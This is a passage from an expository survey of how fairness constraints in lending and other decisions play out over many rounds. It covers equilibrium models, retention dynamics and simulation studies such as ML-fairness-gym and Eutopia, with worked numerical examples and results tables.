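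In the accompanying simulation, the outcome is owning a home. High earners make up 80% of one group and 60% of the other. Without a loan, 30% of low earners and 80% of high earners become homeowners. A loan multiplies the odds by ten, which raises low earners' chance to 81%. One classifier predicts from income alone, and in training its predictions are equally reliable for both groups. Loan officers then approve more of the low earners in the poorer group, as a form of affirmative action. If they raise that approval rate from 30% to 90%, the share of these people who become homeowners rises from 45% to 76%, based on the simulation's figures. The prediction that they would not own a home is then right for only 24% of them, down from 55%, while it is still right for 55% of low earners in the other group.

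A second classifier uses a random number unrelated to income or homes, so it has equal error rates in both groups. When loan officers approve more members of the poorer group who receive positive predictions, the classifier's error rates fall in that group only. It then violates equal opportunity because it has become more accurate for the poorer group.

In both cases the group whose figures changed received more loans and bought more homes, so failing the criterion after deployment is not in itself evidence of harm. Auditors cannot assume that a fairness test passed on training data will still hold once the system is in use. The more the predictions influence decisions, the larger the discrepancy can become. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, lists later work by Jin and others that reached a similar conclusion and proposed an algorithm to preserve fairness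 across deployments.

Mishler and Dalmasso recommend defining fairness by the outcome each person would have had without the loan, since the lender's decisions cannot change it. Nobody observes this outcome for people who got a loan, and estimating it generally requires data on everything that influenced both the decision and the result. The fairness guarantee also assumes that the population stays the same, so it does not cover a lender whose loans change people's credit scores.

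### When a fairer policy also pays

A lender that looks one round ahead has a reason to approve slightly riskier applicants than a myopic one. Suppose an applicant is at the 80% break-even point, so a loan earns nothing on average. If the applicant repays and their chance of repaying the next loan rises to 90%, the next loan will earn 0.5 on average. If they default, the lender can refuse them next time and lose nothing more. The first loan therefore adds an expected $0.8\times0.5=0.4$ in the following round, whereas a refusal adds nothing.

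Valdrighi and colleagues build on this in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*. Their lender chooses cut-offs to minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{lender's loss}+\lambda\times\text{unfairness},$$

where the weight $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1. On today's data, a higher weight can reduce unfairness only at some cost to the lender. They then evaluate each policy on the population that it creates, and ask whether some higher weight would have been at least as good on both counts and better on one.

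The answer depends on how unfairness is defined. Under a "Rawlsian" definition, after the philosopher John Rawls, unfairness is the loss of the worse-off group, measured for example by that group's refusal rate. Reducing it never requires the lender to refuse more people in either group. If the lender's loss is purely financial and repayment raises scores, as in the 80% example, then every sufficiently small weight, including zero, is a mistake, because some fairer policy gives the lender a lower loss without increasing refusals in the worse-off group. Under an "egalitarian" definition, unfairness is the gap between the groups, as in demographic parity, and the lender can close it partly by refusing more people in the better-off group. A fairer policy is then better only if the lender gains more from the worse-off group than it loses on the better-off group, and if the worse-off group does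 not overtake the better-off group after deployment.

The two definitions gave different results when Valdrighi and colleagues tested the theory on the same kind of credit data, with Black applicants as 12% of the sample. A refusal lowered an applicant's score by 50 points, a default lowered it by 150, and repayment raised it by 75. Under the egalitarian definition, the cut-off for white applicants rose from about 600 to 700 as the weight on fairness approached 0.4, and the lender's later loss was lowest when it ignored fairness. Under the Rawlsian definition, that cut-off barely moved, and every weight below about 0.19 was a mistake. This minimum was about 0.09 when repayment added 37.5 points and about 0.27 when it added 150. At the minimum weights, the cut-off for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 620, 580 and 550 when repayment added 37.5, 75 and 150 points respectively.

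This is consistent with the harm Liu's team found, because demographic parity corresponds to the egalitarian definition and requires full equality, however far the lender must lower a cut-off. The favourable result is also limited because it compares losses in the round after deployment and leaves out what the lender gives up in the first round. The lender gives up very little when the cut-off is just below the break-even point, but lowering a cut-off from 655 to 550 is a large change, and the later gain may not make up for the initial loss.

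Fewer refusals also do not guarantee higher scores. If refusal leaves scores unchanged, a small weight raises scores on average only when the lender's break-even point is above the borrower's, because the newly approved people then fall between the two points. In the worked example, these points are 80% for the lender and 67% for the borrower.

A lender that counts its prediction errors can appear to do better because borrowers have become less qualified. Take an applicant with a 50% chance of repaying. If the lender refuses, its implied prediction of default will be wrong half the time, both now and in the next round. Now suppose the lender approves the loan, and that default would cut the applicant's chance of repaying to 20% while repayment would leave it at 50%. In the next round, the lender would be wrong half the time if the applicant had repaid, but only 20% of the time if the applicant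 had defaulted and it then refused them. Its expected error rate in that round is therefore 35%, compared with 50% if it had refused at the start.

Valdrighi and colleagues produced this effect on the credit data by assuming that a default lowers a borrower's score by 150 points and that nothing raises it. As the fairness weight increased from zero, the lender's accuracy after deployment improved while Black applicants became less likely to repay. When they measured the same policies by profit, no positive weight did better than a weight of zero.

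## Theory with many rounds: where repeated constraints lead

After one round of lending, borrowers who repaid and borrowers who defaulted apply again, and the lender sets new cut-offs for a changed population. In the 2020 paper on qualification, Zhang and colleagues follow this process until it reaches equilibrium, then compare the groups' qualification rates with and without a fairness constraint in every round.

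Researchers typically judge long-run fairness by this equilibrium. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) proposes testing instead whether both groups gain equally in qualification on average. A policy can pass that test and still leave a large gap, because groups that started at 34% and 76% and gained equally would stay 42 points apart.

### From one round to the next

The lender cannot see who is qualified. It sees a feature $x$, such as a credit score, which tends to be higher for qualified people. Let $\alpha_g$ be the qualification rate of group $g$, and let $f_{g,1}(x)$ and $f_{g,0}(x)$ describe how scores are spread among its qualified and unqualified members. The chance that an applicant with score $x$ is qualified is then

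$$q_g(x)=\frac{\alpha_g f_{g,1}(x)}{\alpha_g f_{g,1}(x)+(1-\alpha_g)f_{g,0}(x)}.$$

Suppose a score is twice as common among qualified people as among unqualified ones. An applicant with that score has an 86% chance of being qualified if 76% of their group is qualified, but a 51% chance if only 34% is. A profit-maximising lender therefore demands a higher score from the group with the lower qualification rate, even if scores are equally informative in both groups.

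A constraint ties the two cut-offs together. As explained earlier, demographic parity requires the repayment probabilities at the cut-offs to average out to the break-even point. Equal opportunity requires the same of their harmonic average, weighted by the number of qualified people in each group. For example, if the break-even point is 80% and one group's cut-off is at 70%, equal opportunity puts the other group's cut-off at about 93% when the groups have equally many qualified people. Demographic parity puts it at 90% when the groups are the same size.

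After the decisions, some people's qualifications change. Write $T_{yd}$ for a group's transition probabilities, where $y$ is 1 for a qualified person and 0 for an unqualified one, and $d$ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. Averaging them over the lender's decisions gives $g_0$, the chance that an unqualified member becomes qualified, and $g_1$, the chance that a qualified member stays qualified. The group's qualification rate in the next round is

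$$\alpha_{t+1}=g_0\,(1-\alpha_t)+g_1\,\alpha_t.$$

The qualification rate $\alpha$ stops changing when it equals $g_0/(1-g_1+g_0)$. In the full model, $g_0$ and $g_1$ change from round to round, because the lender moves its cut-offs whenever either group's qualification rate changes.

### Equal opportunity for ever, with a lasting gap

Suppose in every round a lender approves 60% of the qualified people and 20% of the unqualified people in both groups, so equal opportunity holds in each round. Loans help both groups, but help group A more.

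| Chance of being qualified next round | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified and refused | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Unqualified and approved | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Qualified and refused | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Qualified and approved | 0.9 | 0.8 |

In group A, a qualified person stays qualified with probability $0.4\times0.7+0.6\times0.9=0.82$, and an unqualified person becomes qualified with probability $0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.4=0.24$. The group's qualification rate settles at $0.24/(0.18+0.24)$, or about 57%. For group B, the same calculation gives probabilities of 0.76 and 0.22, and a qualification rate of about 48%.

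The starting point does not change the long-run outcome. If both groups begin at 50%, they are at 53% and 49% after one round and keep moving apart. Even if group B begins well ahead, it eventually falls behind. An auditor who checked true positive rates would find 60% for both groups in every round, while the overall approval rates settled at 43% and 39%.

### Existence, uniqueness and oscillation

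Zhang and colleagues prove that the full model has at least one equilibrium if the cut-offs respond smoothly to the qualification rates and no transition is certain or impossible. There may be several equilibria, and then where the groups end up can depend on where they started. The paper gives conditions that rule out multiple equilibria, which hold when approval and refusal have similar effects on people's later qualifications, so that no round changes the population very much.

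Even when there is only one equilibrium, a population may never reach it. For example, 10% of its members might be qualified the round after a loan and 90% the round after a refusal. If the lender approves everyone when the qualification rate is high and nobody when it is low, the rate alternates between 90% and 10% forever.

### "Leg-up" and "lack of motivation"

The main results compare two regimes. In the leg-up regime, approval makes both qualified and unqualified people more likely to be qualified next time. In the lack-of-motivation regime, approval makes both less likely to be qualified next time.

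Suppose first that the groups have identical score distributions but different transition probabilities. Zhang and colleagues prove (their Theorem 4) that demographic parity and equal opportunity each narrow the gap or leave it unchanged in the leg-up regime. In the lack-of-motivation regime, both constraints widen the gap or leave it unchanged. The group that would have been behind without a constraint stays behind in both regimes.

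This happens because the constraints change the lender's cut-offs. Without a constraint, the lender is stricter with the group that has the lower qualification rate. Equal opportunity requires the same cut-off for both groups, since qualified applicants' scores have the same distribution in each, and demographic parity requires a more lenient cut-off for the weaker group. Either way, the weaker group gets more loans, which improves its qualification rate only if loans help borrowers become or stay qualified.

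The example above can show both effects. Suppose that without a constraint the lender would approve 70% of the qualified and 30% of the unqualified people in group A, but only 50% and 10% in group B. For the lack-of-motivation regime, suppose that after a refusal, unqualified people in both groups have a 0.3 chance of becoming qualified and qualified people have a 0.8 chance of staying qualified. Suppose also that approval lowers both chances by 0.1 in group A and by 0.2 in group B.

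| Regime | Lender's approval rates | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg-up | Higher for A | 62% | 46% | 16 |
| Leg-up | Equal | 57% | 48% | 9 |
| Lack of motivation | Higher for A | 50% | 48% | 2 |
| Lack of motivation | Equal | 52% | 45% | 7 |

In the leg-up regime, the constraint leaves a nine-point gap, but the gap would have been larger without it. So a lasting gap under a per-step constraint does not prove that the constraint caused it.

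The effects vary greatly in size. Zhang and colleagues computed equilibria for 18 randomly generated sets of transition probabilities, nine for each regime. In one leg-up case, the gap fell from 61 points without a constraint to 49 under equal opportunity and 36 under demographic parity. In another, it fell only from 18.2 points to 18.0 and 17.7, respectively. In one lack-of-motivation case, the gap grew from 18 points to 21 under equal opportunity and 28 under demographic parity. Demographic parity had the larger effect in all 18 cases, whether it narrowed or widened the gap.

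### When scores differ between groups

Theorem 3 concerns cases where the groups would reach equal qualification rates without any constraint. If the score distributions are the same in both groups, the lender's own cut-offs already satisfy both criteria, and a constraint changes nothing. If the distributions differ, either constraint moves the cut-offs and breaks the equality. Zhang and colleagues show that such cases exist for any common qualification rate, but note that equality without a constraint requires specific parameter values, so it should be rare.

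Theorem 5 covers groups that respond to decisions identically but differ in their scores. Qualified people score equally well in both groups, while unqualified people in group $b$ tend to score lower than those in group $a$. The unqualified members of group $a$ are easier to mistake for good borrowers, so more of them get loans and the advantage a loan brings. If a good loan earns the lender enough relative to the cost of a bad one, equal opportunity always narrows the resulting gap, and group $b$ never overtakes group $a$. Demographic parity either narrows the gap or reverses which group is behind.

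The theorem allows a reversal but does not imply a large one, and the reversals in the paper's own calculations were tiny. Demographic parity reversed the order in five of nine randomly generated cases, never by more than 0.06 percentage points. It also brought the gap below 0.2 percentage points in all nine, including one where the gap was 26 points without a constraint and 17 under equal opportunity.

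### Changing the cut-offs or the transitions

One alternative Zhang and colleagues consider is for the institution to keep the constraint but use different cut-offs from those that maximise immediate profit. Lower cut-offs raise both groups' qualification rates at equilibrium in the leg-up regime, and higher cut-offs raise them in the lack-of-motivation regime. The institution gives up immediate profit, but does not necessarily earn less over the whole period.

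The gap between two groups can grow even when both groups' rates rise. If the lender in the main example approved 80% of qualified and 40% of unqualified people in both groups, group A would settle at 67% and group B at 52%. Both would be better off, but the gap would grow from 9 points to 14.

A lender that gives up the constraint can use separate cut-offs to aim for equal qualification rates. This works only if both groups can reach the same rate. In the example, refusing everyone leaves both groups at 40%, while approving everyone takes group A to 80% and group B to 60%, so a common rate has to lie between 40% and 60%. To raise group B to group A's 57%, the lender would have to approve all of group B's qualified members and two thirds of its unqualified ones. It could instead halve its approval rates in group A, which would lower that group to 48%. Both policies violate equal opportunity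 in every round.

The remaining option is to change the transition probabilities, for instance by supporting borrowers after they get a loan. Raising any of these four probabilities raises the group's qualification rate at equilibrium. If qualified people in group B who were approved had the same 0.9 chance of staying qualified as those in group A, group B's qualification rate would settle at 55% instead of 48%, with no change in the lender's decisions. Zhang and colleagues relate this to research on group lending, in which effective training and leadership among borrowers can improve repayment.

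### Runs on credit and criminal-justice data

Zhang and colleagues started from FICO credit scores, with a population that was 12% Black, with an initial repayment rate of 34%, and 88% white, with a rate of 76%. They simulated everything after the first round. They assumed the leg-up regime throughout and varied two of the transition probabilities: the chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified after a loan, and the chance that a qualified person stays qualified after a refusal.

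When both groups had the same transition probabilities, Black borrowers remained the disadvantaged group, but demographic parity generally brought the repayment rates close to equality. Equal opportunity could also produce equality if qualified people were likely to stay qualified after a refusal, but if they were unlikely to, it made the gap worse as loans became more helpful to unqualified people. Theorem 5 does not exclude this, because it assumes that qualified people have the same scores in both groups, which may not be true of real scores. When Black borrowers had lower transition probabilities than white borrowers, the gap grew further.

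The other runs used records of 5,278 people from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Here the "qualification" was reoffending and the decision was incarceration. These runs had no fairness constraint and showed how complicated the dynamics can become. When the simulation assumed that incarceration made everyone less likely to reoffend, the reoffending rate oscillated under 29% of the transition probabilities tested. Comparing equilibria cannot show which policy is fairer in such cases, because the rate never settles. A higher threshold for incarceration reduced the share of oscillating cases to 12%, and a lower one raised it to 36%.

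### Employers' beliefs and workers' effort

The model of Zhang and colleagues takes the transition probabilities as given. Economists had earlier studied why approval might weaken effort. In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) modelled employers who cannot directly see whether a worker has the skills for a better job. Such an employer relies on an imperfect test and on its beliefs about the worker's group, which is called statistical discrimination. If it expects few workers in a group to be skilled, it requires a higher test score from that group. Training then leads to the better job less often, so fewer of the group's members train and the employer's belief comes true, even if the groups began with equal abilities.

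Requiring employers to give both groups the better job at the same rate can break this cycle. Employers lower the bar for the disadvantaged group, more of its members find training worthwhile, and the stereotype disappears. But if the bar is too low, workers have less reason to train. Suppose the better job pays an extra 100, and 90% of trained workers but only 30% of untrained ones pass the test. Training then raises a worker's expected pay by 60. If the employer lowers the bar until 98% of trained and 80% of untrained workers pass, training adds only 18, and workers whose training costs between 18 and 60 no longer train.

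Coate and Loury prove that affirmative action can leave employers with a correct belief that the groups differ in productivity. Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008), in *Experimenting with affirmative action*, call this outcome the patronising equilibrium and the favourable one the benign equilibrium. In the patronising equilibrium, employers meet the hiring requirement every round, but the difference in skills persists.

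Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, reach a much more favourable conclusion. Their workers first enter a temporary labour market, where firms must hire the same proportion of each group, and later move to a permanent one, where firms hire freely on the basis of past performance. People from a group with a better reputation can acquire skills more easily. Under the hiring rule, the groups converge to a unique, stable state in which their reputations are equal. As they converge, the rule has less and less effect, until firms would hire both groups in equal proportion even without it.

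Without the rule, even a group-blind standard preserves inequality, because members of the group with the worse reputation need more resources to meet it. Hu and Chen also prove that when there are fewer skilled workers than employers would hire, the equal state leaves the disadvantaged group better off than group-blind hiring or statistical discrimination would, and the other group no worse off.

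The two models' results differ partly because firms observe different things. In Coate and Loury's model, firms rely on an imperfect test that some untrained workers pass, so a lower threshold can weaken the incentive to train. In Hu and Chen's model, firms observe exactly how much each applicant has invested in skills. A worker who invests less than the group's threshold gets no skilled job, so even a low threshold preserves some incentive to invest. Their result also depends on the assumptions that ability is identically distributed in both groups and that success by some members makes skills easier to acquire for the group's next generation.

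### Groups that differ only in where they start

Inequality can last even when the groups respond to decisions in the same way. Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, study an institution that can tell perfectly who is qualified. Without a constraint, it accepts all qualified people and nobody else, which satisfies equal opportunity. Both groups reach the same equilibrium if the dynamics have only one stable equilibrium, but if there are several, a group that starts with a low share of qualified people can settle at a low one.

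In this model, an institution can satisfy demographic parity by rejecting qualified people from the advantaged group (under-acceptance) or by accepting unqualified people from the disadvantaged group (over-acceptance). Which is more profitable depends on the groups' sizes. If a qualified person brings a gain of 1 and an unqualified person a loss of 4, the institution chooses over-acceptance when the advantaged group is more than 80% of the population, and under-acceptance when it is less.

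Under-acceptance leads to equality under the mild assumption that qualified people are at least as likely as unqualified ones to be qualified next time. If the groups would otherwise have remained unequal, however, it can make them equal by leaving the population less qualified. Over-acceptance does not guarantee equality, and can break an equality that would have arisen without it. When it does equalize groups that would have remained unequal, the population ends up at least as qualified as it would have been without the constraint. Mouzannar and colleagues connect this to a dispute about university admissions over the "mismatch hypothesis", which holds that admitting unqualified students reduces the number who are qualified later, and either side of that dispute can be right in their model.

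Over-acceptance under the constraint can also raise the institution's total gain over time. This happens if the groups would have become equal anyway, but only slowly, and the constraint speeds this up enough.

Raab and Liu (2021) describe in *Unintended Selection* how a gap between groups can last for ever. People copy only what seems to work for others in their own group. The lender uses one cut-off for everyone, which satisfies equalised odds because scores are equally informative in both groups. This stricter criterion requires the groups to have the same true positive rate and the same share of unqualified people approved.

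The cut-off depends only on the qualification rate of the whole population. At some overall rate, qualified and unqualified people do equally well, so nobody has a reason to copy anyone else. Only this overall rate is fixed, so any gap between the groups can persist, such as one group staying at 30% and the other at 70%. In simulations with two equal groups, demographic parity led to a patronising equilibrium, while separate profit-maximising cut-offs led to equal qualification rates because each group adjusted on its own. The constraint prevented equality that would have arisen without it, even though the groups had identical score distributions. Theorem 3 rules this out when each policy has a single equilibrium.

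Raab and Liu consider the strict isolation of groups their weakest assumption. They expect that even a little copying between groups would eventually produce equality under a single cut-off.

*Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*, by Williams and Kolter (2019), describes a model in which constraints work much better. Each group has an average repayment probability $\mu$. If the lender approves a share $s$ of the group, and those people repay with average probability $m$, the next average is

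$$\mu_{t+1}=\beta\,s\,m+\nu\,(1-s),$$

where $\nu$ is a low level towards which refusal pushes the group, and $\beta$ is slightly below one because default does more harm than repayment does good. In their example $\nu$ is 0.2, $\beta$ is 0.99 and the lender charges 25% interest. An unconstrained lender that plans ahead separately for each group leads any group starting above 76% to 98%, and any group starting below it to 62%. A myopic lender with the same interest rate would use one fixed cut-off for everyone, and the groups would converge.

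Williams and Kolter prove that several constraints, including demographic parity and equal opportunity, make the groups converge even when the lender plans ahead. Under these constraints, the group with the lower average never faces a stricter cut-off, and refusal is harmful, so that group catches up. The proof requires that interest rates not be too high, though in their example any rate up to about 395% is low enough. It also requires the lender to judge both groups equally accurately. If its estimates are less accurate for one group, the groups never converge except in trivial cases. But in the model of Mouzannar and colleagues, the groups can stay equal despite such errors.

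Williams and Kolter also started their model with real credit data on Black and white borrowers and, as in the FICO runs, simulated everything after that. Equal opportunity improved both groups' repayment averages. Demographic parity did too, after a temporary decline for white borrowers. A single cut-off for everyone left both groups worse off than any other policy did.

### Who stays in the pool

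So far, everyone has kept applying. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, study what happens when people leave a service that works badly for them. If group $g$ has $N_{g,t}$ users, a share $r$ of them stay, and $b_g$ new ones arrive, then

$$N_{g,t+1}=r(L_g)\,N_{g,t}+b_g.$$

The retention rate $r$ falls as the group's average loss $L_g$ (for example, its error rate) rises. The provider retrains its model each round to minimise average loss over current users, so a smaller group has less influence on the next model.

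Suppose 1,000 new users join each of two groups every round, and the share of each group that leaves equals its error rate. With 20% errors in both groups, each settles at 5,000 users. If a retrained model makes 10% errors for one group and 50% for the other, their sizes move towards 10,000 and 2,000. The better-served group then makes up 83% of the training data, and the provider has even more reason to favour it.

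This process can start by accident even if the model is fair at first. In one of the paper's examples, two equally large groups have true values of −1 and 1, and the provider must choose one estimate for everyone, so the fair choice is zero. With squared error as the loss and a retention rate of $e^{-L}$, the equations imply that if one group becomes slightly larger, its lead grows by about 10% a round and the estimate moves towards that group's value. In a simulated classification task, two groups began with similar accuracy, but ordinary training usually caused one group's accuracy to collapse after about 300 rounds.

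Hashimoto and colleagues propose training for the worst case instead of the average. Their method, distributionally robust optimisation, ignores examples whose loss is below some level and gives extra weight to those far above it. It needs no information about who belongs to which group, only a lower limit on group size. If it keeps every group's loss low enough, no group shrinks below that limit. In the classification task, it kept accuracy at about 80%.

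Hashimoto and colleagues also collected feedback from 1,000 user sessions with text-autocomplete systems trained on different mixtures of tweets in African-American and Standard American English, including whether users would continue using the system. When they put these answers into the model, robust training raised retention for African-American English from 70% to 85%, with a slight decline for the other group. They measured users' willingness to stay but simulated the changes over time. They consider robust training unsuitable for loans, because the people it protects may not match the groups known to suffer discrimination.

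Adding a fairness constraint to ordinary training doesn't necessarily keep both groups in the pool. Zhang and colleagues cite the 2019 paper on group retention as evidence that static criteria meant to protect disadvantaged groups can harm them in the long run.

Suppose, for example, that 80% of group $a$ and 50% of group $b$ are qualified, and a lender approves 90% of qualified and 10% of unqualified people in both. Equal opportunity holds, but the approval rates are 74% and 50%. If refused applicants leave, approved ones return and 1,000 new people from each group arrive every round, group $a$ settles at about 3,850 applicants and group $b$ at 2,000. Demographic parity would have kept the groups the same size. If people left because of wrong decisions instead, the original policy would keep the sizes equal, since 10% of decisions are wrong in both groups. Which criterion keeps the groups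 the same size therefore depends on why people leave.

### What decides the direction

For the people who stay, the effect of a constraint depends largely on what an extra loan does. Suppose a constraint makes the lender approve one more applicant, who is qualified with probability $p$. The expected change in the number of qualified people next round is

$$p\,(T_{11}-T_{10})+(1-p)\,(T_{01}-T_{00}).$$

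Both terms are positive in the leg-up regime and negative in the lack-of-motivation regime. Ordinary lending may fit neither regime. If repaying a loan improves a borrower's credit record and defaulting damages it, as in the one-round model of Liu and colleagues, a loan helps qualified people and harms unqualified ones. Zhang and colleagues exclude such mixed cases from their theorems because small changes in the score distributions or transition probabilities can reverse the conclusion.

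The formula shows how small these changes can be. Suppose the break-even point is an 80% chance of repaying, and a loan lowers an unqualified person's chance of being qualified next round by 20 percentage points. For an applicant at that point, the two effects cancel if a loan raises a qualified person's chance by 5 points. An extra loan helps on average if the gain is 6 points and harms if it is 4. If the constraint lowers the cut-off to people with a 50% chance of repaying, the gain for qualified people would have to be 20 points for the effects to cancel.

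A lender is unlikely to know these numbers so precisely. Because of selective labels, it cannot calculate from its records how many of the good borrowers it refused stayed qualified. To distinguish an effect of 4 points from one of 6, it would have to refuse thousands of good borrowers at random and find out whether they stayed qualified. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that transition probabilities are extremely hard to measure. In the FICO runs with identical transitions for both groups, they tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 for each of the two probabilities they varied.

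## Simulation experiments

Simulations can cover the mixed cases that Zhang and colleagues exclude, where loans help some borrowers and harm others. Researchers write rules for who applies, who repays and how people change afterwards, then simulate a lender's decisions over many rounds.

Real credit data are only snapshots, and Palit and colleagues argue that testing potentially harmful rules on real applicants would be unethical and conflict with fair-lending regulations. Simulation avoids these problems, as well as the problem of selective labels. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* for Google's ML-fairness-gym toolkit, researchers can look up whether a refused applicant would have repaid and test at any point what a different decision would have led to.

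### Lending over many rounds

D'Amour, Srinivasan and others used this toolkit in *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020) to extend the one-round lending model of Liu and colleagues. Two grots start with different credit scores, and people can apply again with scores changed by their earlier loans. The bank learns its cut-offs from the loans it has already made. One version of the bank maximises immediate profit, and the other does so while keeping true positive rates equal across the groups at every step.

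Srinivasan reports that the constrained bank sometimes used a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group than the profit-maximising bank would have. That group's scores fell more than the other group's, and the credit gap ended up wider than under profit maximisation. But the constrained bank gave the disadvantaged group significantly more loans, so whether the group was worse off depends on whether scores or access to credit matter more.

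Palit and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that single-step analyses fail to predict long-run behaviour, even in a simple model with a fixed pool of applicants. They are right about the pooled true positive rates, which were unequal because of Simpson's paradox. But for the credit gap, the one-round analysis had already given the correct direction.

The same paper has two other environments. In one, college applicants can pay to raise their scores, for instance through coaching, and the college can respond with a stricter cut-off. ML-fairness-gym bases this environment partly on *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018), whose central theorem is that whenever an institution gains from such a response, the burden on the people it judges increases. That burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups. Suppose an extra point costs a richer applicant $50 and a poorer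 one $100. If the college raises its cut-off by ten points, a qualified applicant who would have only just got in before must now spend $500 if richer, or $1,000 if poorer.

The other environment concerns allocating attention, such as police patrols, across several places. Patrols discover incidents only where they go, so a heavily patrolled place builds up a longer record and appears to need more patrols. The environment draws on *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues, 2018), which adapts equal opportunity to the allocation of a limited resource such as loans or police officers. In both environments, as in lending, each round's decision changes the scores or records used in the next.

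### A population that can stop applying

In Eutopia, a lending simulator by Palit and colleagues, the number of applications also depends on the lender's past actions. It simulates 12,000 men and 12,000 women drawn from a public dataset of incomes. Each person starts with between $10,000 and $200,000, depending on their predicted income, and men start with $13,200 more than women on average. A typical loan is $30,000. Repaying it adds about $5,100 to the borrower's wealth, while a default costs the lender the whole loan and the borrower nothing. At 18% interest, the lender breaks even on an applicant with about a 15% risk of default.

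That risk runs from 25% for the poorest person in each group to 5% for the richest, and it never changes. Because men and women are ranked separately, the two groups are equally safe to lend to, even though the men are richer.

Richer groups apply more often. If $\mu_g$ is a group's average wealth and $\bar\mu$ the average for everyone, the group's basic rate of applications is proportional to

$$\max\big(0.5,\;4\,\mu_g/\bar\mu-2\big).$$

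When men's average wealth is 25% above the overall average and women's is 25% below it, men apply three times as often as women. When the gap widens to 37.5% above and below, men apply seven times as often. Each approval also encourages more applications from the same group, but this effect almost disappears within 3.5 units of simulated time, so the lasting differences in application rates come from wealth.

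The lender maximises its profit over time plus one of six fairness terms. Each term is based on either the groups' average wealth or their true positive rates, and aims to reduce the gap between the groups, raise the worse-off group's figure or raise the sum of both groups' figures. After a period of training, each run lasts 3,000 episodes of 200 decision rounds. Palit and colleagues ran every version with ten random seeds, the starting numbers for the simulation's random draws.

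| Fairness term | Final wealth gap, in thousands of dollars (mean ± spread across seeds) | Ahead on average | Profit, relative to no fairness term |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,181 ± 110 | Men | 100% |
| Gap in true positive rates | 1,087 ± 332 | Men | 99% |
| Lower true positive rate | 208 ± 1,329 | Men | 90% |
| Sum of true positive rates | 535 ± 1,187 | Men | 90% |
| Gap in wealth, fixed weight | 46.5 ± 82 | Men | 65% |
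| Gap in wealth, adjusting weight | 72 ± 298 | Men | 17% |
| Poorer group's wealth | 3,082 ± 27 | Women | 17% |
| Total wealth | 1,956 ± 1,013 | Women | 63% |

Penalising the gap in true positive rates had almost no effect on inequality. The final wealth gap was 94 smaller than with no fairness term, but with ten seeds each, the standard error of that difference is about 111. Penalising the wealth gap directly worked far better. The best result, a gap of 46.5 at about two thirds of the maximum profit, came when Palit and colleagues fixed the weight on fairness in advance. When the weight adjusted itself during the run, as it did for the other objectives, the lender kept only 17% of the maximum profit.

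All these results come from a learning program that uses a simplified copy of the simulator to model how applicants will respond to its policy. No real lender would have such a copy. A standard learning program ended up approving nearly everyone under five of the six objectives, and the final gap was above 3,100 each time.

### Why the equal-opportunity penalty faded

The weight on the fairness term rises while the lender misses its target and falls once the lender meets it. For the gap in true positive rates, the target is at most 10 percentage points. If $k$ is the weight, then after each episode

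$$k_{\text{new}}=k+0.1\times\frac{\text{gap}-0.10}{0.10}.$$

The weight starts at 0.5. With a gap of 2 points, it falls by 0.08 per episode and is close to zero after seven of the 3,000 episodes. After that, the lender maximises profit unless the gap exceeds 10 points again.

A profit-maximising lender has little reason to let approval rates for men and women differ by more than 10 percentage points, because they are equally safe borrowers and the most profitable policy treats them much alike. The rates ended about one percentage point apart. But men were richer and applied more often, so they received more loans, became richer still and applied even more. By the end, the average man had received 318 loans and the average woman 80. The share of women who received a loan in a given episode peaked at 5–7% and then fell to 1.8%, while the share of men rose to 12%.

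The inequality appeared slowly. The lender favoured women at first, while the fairness term still mattered, and the wealth gap stayed below 150 for the first 900 episodes. A simulation that ended there would have made the policy look much better.

Palit and colleagues describe this as the delayed harm that Liu and colleagues identified, but the mechanism is different. In Liu and colleagues' model, the constraint changes the lender's decisions and leads to more defaults. In Eutopia, the constraint changes very little, and the gap grows because nothing limits it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that equal opportunity can be too weak to prevent long-run inequality, but poor evidence that equal opportunity causes that inequality.

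It is also a loose test of equal opportunity as this field usually defines it. The simulator labels people creditworthy if their details predicted a high income at the start, and this label never changes. Everyone has at least a 75% chance of repaying, so many people not labeled creditworthy would also repay.

The gap depends more on how applications vary with wealth than on the lender's criterion. When Palit and colleagues tested fixed rules, a lender that approved people at random, ignoring both sex and wealth, ended with a gap of 1,379, which is larger than the gap under profit maximisation. A lender that knew everyone's exact risk and approved only profitable loans ended at 1,517, and one that approved everybody ended at 3,263. Only refusing everyone kept the gap at its original 13.2. They argue that any asymmetry comes from the lender's policy, since both groups respond to approvals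 in the same way, but the initial difference in wealth and the rule for applications are enough to produce a large gap under an even-handed policy.

The same feedback can favour women. When the fairness term rewarded only the wealth of the poorer group, the lender lent heavily to women early on, until they were richer than men. It then moved towards approving everyone, and women stayed ahead because the richer group applies more. They finished with 790 loans each, compared with 80 for men. The gap was more than twice as large as it was with no fairness objective.

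### Averages that hide opposite results

The average gap in some rows of the table understates how far apart the groups finished. With the objective of raising the lower true positive rate, the average gap is only 208, but the spread across ten seeds is 1,329. Men finished far ahead in some runs and women in others, so the gaps largely cancelled out in the average. The typical gap regardless of which group was ahead (the root mean square, calculated from the average and spread) was about 1,300, slightly more than with no fairness term.

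The same calculation gives about 300 for the wealth-gap penalty with an adjusting weight and about 90 with a fixed weight. Penalising the wealth gap is still clearly the most effective policy, but the result is less precise than an average gap of 46.5 suggests. That gap is also more than three times the starting gap, although average wealth had grown enormously by then.

A real society would experience only one of these runs. If a run is equally likely to end with men far ahead or women far ahead, a regulator can learn very little from the average about what to expect.

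### Applicants who feel unfairly treated

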